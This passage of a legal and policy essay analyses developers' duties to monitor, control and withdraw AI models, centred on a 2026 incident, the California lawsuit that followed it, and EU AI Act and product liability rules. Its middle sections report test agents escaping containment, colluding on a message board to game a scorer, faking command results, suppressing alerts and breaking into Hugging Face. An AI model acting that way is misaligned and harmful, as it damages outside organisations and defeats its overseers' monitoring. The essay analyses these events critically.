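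A fairer contract would let the provider withdraw a model immediately only for safety reasons, and would require it to state them. For any other reason, the provider would have to give notice, perhaps the three months that OpenAI gave its developers, and keep the old model running alongside the new one until the notice period ended. A company that invented a safety reason would then be misleading its customers, which is the kind of conduct that Virginia and Oregon are already suing over. O'Brien and colleagues suggest considering refunds after a safety withdrawal, but the case for refunds is stronger when a company withdraws a model to save money, because some of the savings can pay for them.

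## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in July 2026: harm without an outside wrongdoer

Notice periods and fair contracts protect a model's customers, but developers also run models that have no customers yet. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

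The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wants to know the most a model could do, so it tests models without safeguards that its customers' versions have. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

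According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, their most common motive was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. They expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

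Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached some internal data and several credentials but hadn't tampered with its public models or datasets, The Record reported. Its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and complained that the models' safety filters hindered the analysis. OpenAI had left this kind of safeguard out of its test.

### What OpenAI could see

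OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
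| July 5 | Evidence that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity involving internal credentials | Began stopping the test |
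| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and realized that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in between July 11 and 13, before OpenAI made its inquiry on July 17.

Almost all of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Greenblatt adds that their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent facts this embarrassing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from these facts that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

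The decision on June 27 is the hardest to defend, because the responders had already found the message board and connected it to the test. On July 5 OpenAI treated the agents' takeover as a security incident and repaired the weaknesses it found. But the people in charge didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant for keeping the agents contained, even though another team had seen an agent using it in May. Smith's imaginary credit card company also had all the clues but didn't put them together. However, it would have had to combine a customer's private records, while OpenAI only had to combine its own employees' reports about its own test.

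OpenAI also had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used this on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the software would have worked at the time, since OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve it, but even a much worse monitor would have had a better chance of catching the agents than no monitor.

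### Stopping the agents and telling others

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it acted fairly quickly. Responders began stopping the test after the July 19 alert, and early the next day they shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype. But on July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family of models, which shows that a company can have complete control over a model and still not know everywhere it is running.

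OpenAI told the maker of the compromised internal software about a security flaw on July 6. It told Hugging Face about the agents on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, and made its role public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. Because the attack was over, the warning could help Hugging Face understand it but not prevent it.

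### No outside user

The dual-use dilemma involves a third-party wrongdoer, and there was none here. OpenAI designed the environment, started the test, ran the agents on computers it controlled and could have ended the test at any time. The case is more like a virus leaking from a laboratory than a terrorist reading a paper about one, so OpenAI can't blame a third party for the harm.

Blaming the agents wouldn't excuse OpenAI, even if an AI agent can be responsible for something, which is doubtful. Some of the agents did write that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, and then attacked it anyway. But a terrorist's choice reduces a scientist's responsibility partly because the terrorist is a stranger whom the scientist can't observe or stop. OpenAI had trained these agents and could read their reasoning. It later found that one training run behind the prototype had reinforced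 similar kinds of cheating. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

### Duties before release

If a developer's duties began only when it released a model to customers, they would not cover most of what OpenAI did before July 20. People tend to assume there was a release. A statement by a coalition of state attorneys general, in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although OpenAI was only testing it.

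It makes more sense for the duties to monitor and intervene to begin with custody than with release. A developer has more information about a model, and more access to it and control over it, before release than after. The main reasons for limiting those duties are also much weaker before release, because reading a test agent's reasoning doesn't invade a customer's privacy and stopping a test doesn't take a product away from customers. Release brings further duties, such as warning users about faults, but OpenAI's duty of reasonable care to Hugging Face didn't depend on having users.

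Developers may have to run dangerous tests to learn whether a model is dangerous, and if every mishap brought a lawsuit, they might test less and release models whose abilities they didn't understand. This serious concern justifies removing only the safeguards that would spoil the measurement. A filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack, but a monitor that alerts an engineer when an agent leaves the test wouldn't change the results of any agent that stayed inside.

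OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* ties responsibility to control, proposing that governments require developers, hosting companies and users to "secure the systems they control". California's SB 53 covers some dangers from internal use, but it requires a developer to report a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI might have had to report the agents' deception of their developer if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The investigators found faked command results in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied, but the fakes they saw were obvious experiments, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

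### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

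California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a violation could make the total enormous. In either case, the order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

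California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could be destructive, tested them without the usual protections in an environment with exploitable flaws, and then ignored or missed signs that they had got out. OpenAI's best answer is that it had tested the environment, and that the agents got out by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. That answer is weak because the test measured whether models could find unknown flaws, so OpenAI shouldn't have relied on a barrier that would hold only if it had none.

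Foreseeability in negligence law usually concerns the general kind of harm, so nobody had to predict that agents would attack Hugging Face over a misunderstanding about a scorer. In early May, an attack on any outside company might have seemed far-fetched. But by July 7, OpenAI knew that agents in this same test had taken over one of its own services, and it restarted the test anyway. To make a good case about that decision, California doesn't need to prove its allegation that OpenAI's whole culture put growth ahead of safety.

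California and OpenAI also disagree about how the company found out. California's complaint says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own alert revealed the agents' activity inside its network, and its exchange with Hugging Face then connected that activity to the break-in. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but in both accounts Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI did.

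OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. If other labs have the same problem, that is a good argument for a rule covering all of them, but a poor defence to a claim of carelessness. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find a whole industry careless.

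The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. The theft of one company's data doesn't easily fit that definition, so California emphasizes the continuing danger to anything connected to the internet. The 80 incidents could support this argument, but a "loss of control" might mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another incident like the one at Hugging Face. The deception claim avoids that difficulty because it depends on what OpenAI said about its precautions.

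### Keepers of tigers, dogs and reservoirs

Older law on dangerous animals and things covers harm that occurs before any sale. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was strong and the owner had never shown the tiger to the public.

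The law has traditionally treated dog owners more leniently. Under the old common law rule, owners were strictly liable for a bite only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous, although California and many other states have since made owners liable for a first bite. The old rule fits OpenAI's case fairly well, because the agents had already harmed OpenAI itself by July 5.

OpenAI has less of an excuse than the owner of an escaped tiger, who can no longer control the animal. The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers while they attacked someone else's, so OpenAI could have stopped them at any point during the attack. It had also trained them from random numbers, and so had shaped their behaviour far more than an owner shapes a tiger's.

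Other differences help OpenAI. Strict liability for animals and explosives mainly covers physical injury and property damage, whereas Hugging Face lost data and its employees' time. Courts also apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities only to those that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. OpenAI might have prevented the break-in with reasonable care, for example by stopping the test on June 27 or running its existing monitors on it, so negligence is probably the better rule. The argument for strict liability will become stronger if developers keep losing control of their agents despite taking reasonable care.

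Ramakrishnan's objection to making developers pay for their customers' crimes is also weaker here, because OpenAI alone decided to run this test. Some of his concern remains, since the public benefits from learning what a model can do. But it would be strange to make Hugging Face bear the cost of an experiment it never agreed to join.

### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI began requiring that software monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they used tools in training or tests. It also told staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It had already paused some training, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold.

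OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after California sued, sets out safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

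The ban on internet access comes close to accepting a keeper's duty, because it applies whether or not OpenAI ever plans to sell the model. The 35-second halt is only a power, and OpenAI had the power to stop the test on June 27. The 30-minute rule turns that power into something like a duty to intervene, because staff who are unsure must now stop the activity. Both the halt and the rule depend on an alert reaching someone. Boone cites the state's allegation that OpenAI reported in October that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

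OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered initial guidelines, but it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case for ExploitGym might well have revealed that a monitor was missing. But like the reviews between stages, a safety case mostly supports a decision made in advance. Adopting one would amount to accepting a duty of custody only if OpenAI had to reopen it when something like the June alert contradicted it.

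OpenAI has gone least far in telling outsiders about incidents. Its November document has a section on disclosure, and the company says it has notified affected organizations and created a framework for further disclosure. But if California is right that OpenAI withheld details of many of the 80 incidents, the company is still deciding for itself how much the public learns about them.

OpenAI could also drop any of these measures, although breaking a public promise carries some legal risk. California's deception claim relies on assurances the company gave before July. This risk gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. The kind of court order California wants would bind OpenAI whatever it had promised, but it wouldn't bind any other developer.

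## European Union law on AI systems after release

A European Union (EU) regulation binds every company that sells in the EU, unlike a court order, which binds only the company sued. Two EU laws connect a maker's duties to the control it keeps after release. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the providers of some AI systems and models to monitor them, report serious incidents and fix or withdraw any that go wrong. The new Product Liability Directive sets out when a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, and it has specific rules for software that the manufacturer can still update. As of early December 2026, several of the most important provisions had not taken effect.

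### High-risk systems

The AI Act regulates many AI systems according to their purpose. Its high-risk category includes systems that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess borrowers, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A chatbot that helps a novelist isn't high-risk. If a software company builds the chatbot's underlying model into a tool for sifting job applications, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer that uses the tool is its deployer.

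Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the system performs. This duty resembles Germany's duty of product observation but covers only high-risk systems. The data can come from deployers or other sources, but collecting it is much easier for a provider that has custody of the system. A provider that hosts its hiring tool can measure how often the tool rejects women, while one whose software runs on an employer's computers may have to rely on what the employer reports.

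Article 20 obliges the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the act's requirements. Withdrawal stops supply to new customers, and a recall also takes the system out of service for existing ones. For a hosted system there is almost no difference, because switching it off does both. Under section 11 of the American *Restatement*, by contrast, a seller can usually wait for a government order.

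Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system probably contributed to it, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A single death is enough to require a report, whereas California's SB 53 mostly covers catastrophes.

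Deployers must tell the provider about serious incidents immediately, which means within 24 hours under draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The law firm adds that the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. This rule is awkward for a host, whose quickest remedy is often to replace the faulty version, but the host can save an exact copy of the old version, notify the authority and install the new one on the same day.

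### The most powerful models

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause very large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties apply whatever customers use the model for, so they cover the models behind ordinary chatbots.

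A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives the details. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories continue to assess a model after release. They can use user feedback, channels for reporting problems, rewards for people who find flaws, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs. They also give independent evaluators free access to suitable versions of the model. For their most capable models, they normally send the Commission's AI Office an updated risk report at least every six months.

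A signatory that finds the risks are no longer acceptable must add safeguards and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as appropriate. The code sets the same deadlines for reporting incidents as Article 73, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The signatory then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

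Article 93 also lets the European Commission ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. To judge the risk, it can first demand access to the model, which under rules adopted by the European Union can include the model's weights and the servers that host it. A Commission spokesman said in September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

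Under the act, the Commission can require safeguards only where there is "serious and substantiated concern", but there is no equally specific test for a recall. General EU law requires the measure to be proportionate, which should rule out a recall where a filter would be enough. A company with millions of customers could still reasonably want a clearer standard.

### What applies in December 2026

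In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed much of the AI Act. Companies and member states had complained that the technical standards weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules on powerful models kept their original dates, although older models get extra time, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

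| Provision | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | In force since August 2, 2025; models released before then generally have until August 2, 2027 |
| Commission's power to seek a recall of a model (Article 93) | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Correction and recall of high-risk systems (Article 20) | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
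| Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) | Disputed |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |

Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 began or will begin to apply because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the act's third chapter, while these articles are in the ninth. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks new laws, concludes in *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* that both articles have applied to AI in certain regulated products since August 2, 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting.

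The bank's answer makes more sense. The postponed sections contain both the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those sections take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. It would be strange to make providers monitor these systems now and let them stop in 2027. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major changes to old systems, including some that might make them safer.

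One duty after release began on December 2, 2026, when the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. Even a provider that never intended such use breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images without much technical work, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to "correct observed or reported misuse".

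The Omnibus ties this duty to custody. It suggests that providers "retaining effective control", for example through a website, may have to follow up on misuse and offer a way to report it, within the limits of privacy law. Which corrections are reasonable depends on how the provider released the system. The ban is fairly narrow and wouldn't cover many of Grok's pictures, because an image of someone in a bikini doesn't show intimate parts.

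### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. A company that refuses a request can be fined, and the maximum fine under the model rules is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or recall under these rules.

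Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organizations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). OpenAI's case concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Anthropic's case concerns a model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations. She adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

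The investigation may fail because the agents were in tests. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market, and Constantin notes that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission could answer that Article 55 explicitly includes risks from a model's development. That answer would be stronger for agents running on a model already sold in Europe than for OpenAI's prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release. If the lawyers are right, the act has a gap at the stage when a developer has the most control over its model.

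The reporting rules have a similar problem. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### What "manufacturer's control" means

The AI Act is mainly for regulators to enforce, while the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation. Each member state has to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern products already on the market by then.

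Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first supplied the product. This was a sensible defence for the maker of a bicycle whose owner had later fitted bad brakes. The new directive keeps the defence but takes it away when the defect is due to software, an update, a related service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety. In each case, the cause must have been within the manufacturer's control, which can mean either of two things:

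- The manufacturer supplies, connects or integrates a component (including a software update) or modifies the product, or it authorizes or consents to someone else doing so.
- The manufacturer is able to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else.

The ability to send updates is therefore enough, even if the manufacturer never sends one. The old defence assumed that a manufacturer could do nothing about a product once it had left the factory, which isn't true of a manufacturer that can repair the product overnight. Smith made much the same argument about connected cars, but he had to rely on courts to develop it, whereas the directive makes it an explicit rule.

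Control also affects the date as of which a court judges the product. Normally the court considers how safe people were entitled to expect the product to be when it went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, the court instead uses the date the product leaves the manufacturer's control. A hosted model stays under the provider's control as long as the provider runs it, so a court could judge it as it was on the day of the injury. An American court might have to treat each use as a new sale to get the same result.

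### A chatbot's advice about medicines

Suppose a company releases a hosted chatbot in January 2027. At first it correctly warns people not to take ibuprofen with a certain blood thinner. In June the company updates the model to make it more agreeable, and the chatbot starts reassuring people who say they have combined the two before. A user named Marta follows its advice and is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

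The company can't defend itself by pointing out that the January version was safe, because it made the June update. Marta still has to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the company was careless.

Now suppose the company changes nothing. In May, medicines regulators discover that two other drugs, which everyone had thought safe together, can cause heart failure when combined. The chatbot keeps recommending them together, and in September Marta takes both. The chatbot's advice was reasonable in January, but the company could have corrected it in May, so the lack of an update removes the defence. If Marta had fallen ill in March, the company could probably have relied on the separate defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

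The result in September might be different if the company had sold the chatbot on a disc and could not update it. A company that could have supplied a necessary update may have to pay for the harm caused by not supplying it, although the directive doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates.

The company's best remaining argument is that Marta was injured by information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old rules against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt. Marta's lawyers could reply that the chatbot's software produced the advice, whereas a newspaper prints words somebody has written, and that the directive covers software even when people use it over the internet. I expect that reply to succeed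 where an update has broken a working safeguard, but no court has yet decided the point.

The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to recover the cost of a break-in. It would also give little help to people who complain that a provider didn't call the police, since that is a failure by the company's staff and not obviously a defect in its software. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some claims based on carelessness easier, but Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025. National law still governs those claims.

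### The ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids European governments to impose on "intermediary services" a general obligation to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search for signs of illegal activity. A country could not, for example, order a web host to inspect every customer's files for evidence of crime. The host may still choose to look, and a court can order it to act against specific illegal material.

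Article 8 probably applies only in part to a chatbot provider. The most relevant kind of intermediary is a hosting service, which stores information that users provide. A chatbot's answer doesn't fit that description, because the provider's model generates it. Files that a user uploads fit much better, and perhaps so does the user's side of a saved conversation. According to the AI Act's introduction, a chatbot that searches the web can also count as a search engine, and the European Union's Omnibus has provisions for AI systems that are part of a very large platform, such as Grok on X.

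Being a hosting service would bring an obligation as well as protection. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to inform the authorities promptly once it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This duty applies even if the crime is likely but not imminent. If a European court decided that saved ChatGPT conversations count as hosting, a case like Tumbler Ridge could fall under this rule once a reviewer suspected such a crime. The law would then require companies to report known threats, while prohibiting orders that they search everyone for them. American law takes a similar approach to child abuse images.

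### Watching a system and watching its users

The AI Act's monitoring duties mostly avoid this conflict because they concern how a system behaves. The company in Marta's case could ask its chatbot a thousand test questions about medicines every week and compare the answers with a reliable list of dangerous combinations. It would find the fault in the June update without reading any users' conversations. To find a user who is planning to poison somebody, it would have to examine what users write and keep a way to identify them.

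The two kinds of monitoring overlap when the danger comes from misuse. A provider can't learn from test questions alone whether criminals are using its model for cyberattacks, and the Commission's requests for information cover how companies monitor the use of their models. Aggregate analysis like Anthropic's Clio can reveal some misuse without identifying anyone, but linking accounts and reading their conversations involves identifying people. A law meant to make models safe may therefore encourage companies to monitor their users.

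The General Data Protection Regulation applies to all of this, and requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than it needs and to tell people how it uses their data. It gives stronger protection to information about someone's health, religion or sex life, all of which people discuss with chatbots. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deleting it afterwards. The Omnibus extended this permission to other providers and to deployers, but created no equivalent for finding dangerous users.

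A provider can't rely on the AI Act to justify reading everything. It may still be able to justify narrow checks for serious crimes, since data protection law recognizes an interest in reporting threats to the police. That justification weakens as the checks cover more people and the provider keeps the results longer.

### Industry's objections

Companies' complaints that the AI Act was too burdensome had some success. The Omnibus acknowledges that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also drops a plan for a compulsory monitoring template, so that providers can design a monitoring system to suit their own organization. The Commission will publish a voluntary template by September 2027.

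The lack of standards was a good reason to delay detailed technical requirements, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard that hasn't been written. It was a weaker reason to delay incident reports, because a hospital can recognize a patient's death without a European standard, and early reports could have helped the people writing the standards.

Businesses also feared having to report the same incident to several regulators. The European Commission responded to this in draft guidance (2025). Taylor Wessing explains that in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as banking and medical devices, the AI Act would require a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. Another worry is that a report will be used against the company that files it. The Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting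 under the EU AI Act*. However, a report can still help a victim's lawyer find evidence.

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records benefit responsible developers by helping them show that they took care. They point to aviation, where strict documentation rules have reduced uncertainty about liability without stopping innovation. The comparison is more convincing for OpenAI or Google than for a start-up with ten employees. This difference is one reason the act lets smaller companies use simpler paperwork and requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risk.

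Under the Product Liability Directive, makers could limit their liability by selling products they can't update, a problem Smith acknowledged in his own proposal. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will partly address this from December 2027 by requiring makers of many connected products to provide security updates. However, the Act mainly covers security flaws and would not require anyone to correct a chatbot's advice about medicines.

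## GPT-2, GPT-3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: hosting a model or releasing its weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't update the copies other people have downloaded. Publishing weights was normal in AI research until OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 in 2019 and decided to host GPT-3 instead in 2020.

### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs on almost any subject, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) describes a largely negative reaction from academics in the field, some of whom thought OpenAI only wanted media attention.

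OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, straight away and larger ones over the following months. That August, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) left open whether OpenAI would release the largest version. Misuse of the 774-million-weight version, or a discovery by one of the company's research partners, could still have changed the plan. In November OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights. Other developers had released bigger models by then, but *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that OpenAI wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

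In the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI still had to either publish or withhold each model. It could watch what people did with a small model before publishing a larger one, which the H5N1 researchers never had the chance to do with their papers. But if spammers had taken up the August version, OpenAI could have withheld the November one but not recalled the August one. Limiting size was also a crude safeguard because, as Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access*, the smaller models were worse at everything, including the harmless uses.

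### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI hosted GPT-3 and let customers use it only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, and few customers could have run such large models themselves. An API would also let the company respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful. The first two reasons have little to do with safety, but hosting still gave OpenAI control over GPT-3 that it had lacked over GPT-2.

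From the start, OpenAI allowed only approved customers to use the GPT-3 API. It reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it and how open-ended it was. OpenAI worried more about tools that could write unlimited text on any subject than about tools with a narrow purpose. It also promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam.

About two years later, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. This is the best evidence for the company's third reason, because a developer that guesses wrongly about misuse can correct the mistake if it hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights.

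### Shevlane's structured access

Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access. The developer gives people a controlled way to use a model and prevents them from getting around the controls by altering or rebuilding it. He divides the controls on use into those in the software, such as training a model not to give medical diagnoses, and those in the procedure, such as refusing access to customers who want to use the model for diagnosis.

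Shevlane was responding to a debate among AI researchers about "publication norms", meaning which models, code and methods to share. His doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes how researchers had treated models as scientific findings. An author could expect a citation from anyone who built on the work but had no say over what they built.

Shevlane objects that a model is also a tool, and that people can use a tool without the information needed to copy it. Withholding some of the information is a poor way to prevent misuse, because people who know enough to use a technology for good usually know enough to use it for harm. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users either couldn't generate any text or found a substitute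 for the missing code online and could then run the full chatbot, which still produced offensive replies.

A host can draw finer distinctions between uses. Suppose a customer builds a chatbot for mathematics questions only by sending GPT-3 a few sample exchanges with each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about politics. If the customer later drops the restriction, OpenAI can notice the change in the requests and object. Hosting therefore lets the developer control how people use the model, whereas an author can control only what people learn about it.

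Structured access gives a company powers over a model, but the company could host the model for years without using any of them. Shevlane's argument still means that a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't excuse the decision by saying that the only alternative was to keep the model from everybody.

Shevlane also considers ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own computer, such as encrypting the weights so they work only with a secret key, or making the model fail if anyone retrains it. A self-driving car may need this kind of protection because it can't rely on an internet connection. But he thinks it is much harder to control software on somebody else's machine, and the developer still can't watch what the user does.

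### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI hosted its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights. It announced the model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* on October 23, 2026, and offered it through its own apps and API. In early November it put the weights on Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts the number of weights at 2.8 trillion, almost 2,000 times as many as GPT-2 had.

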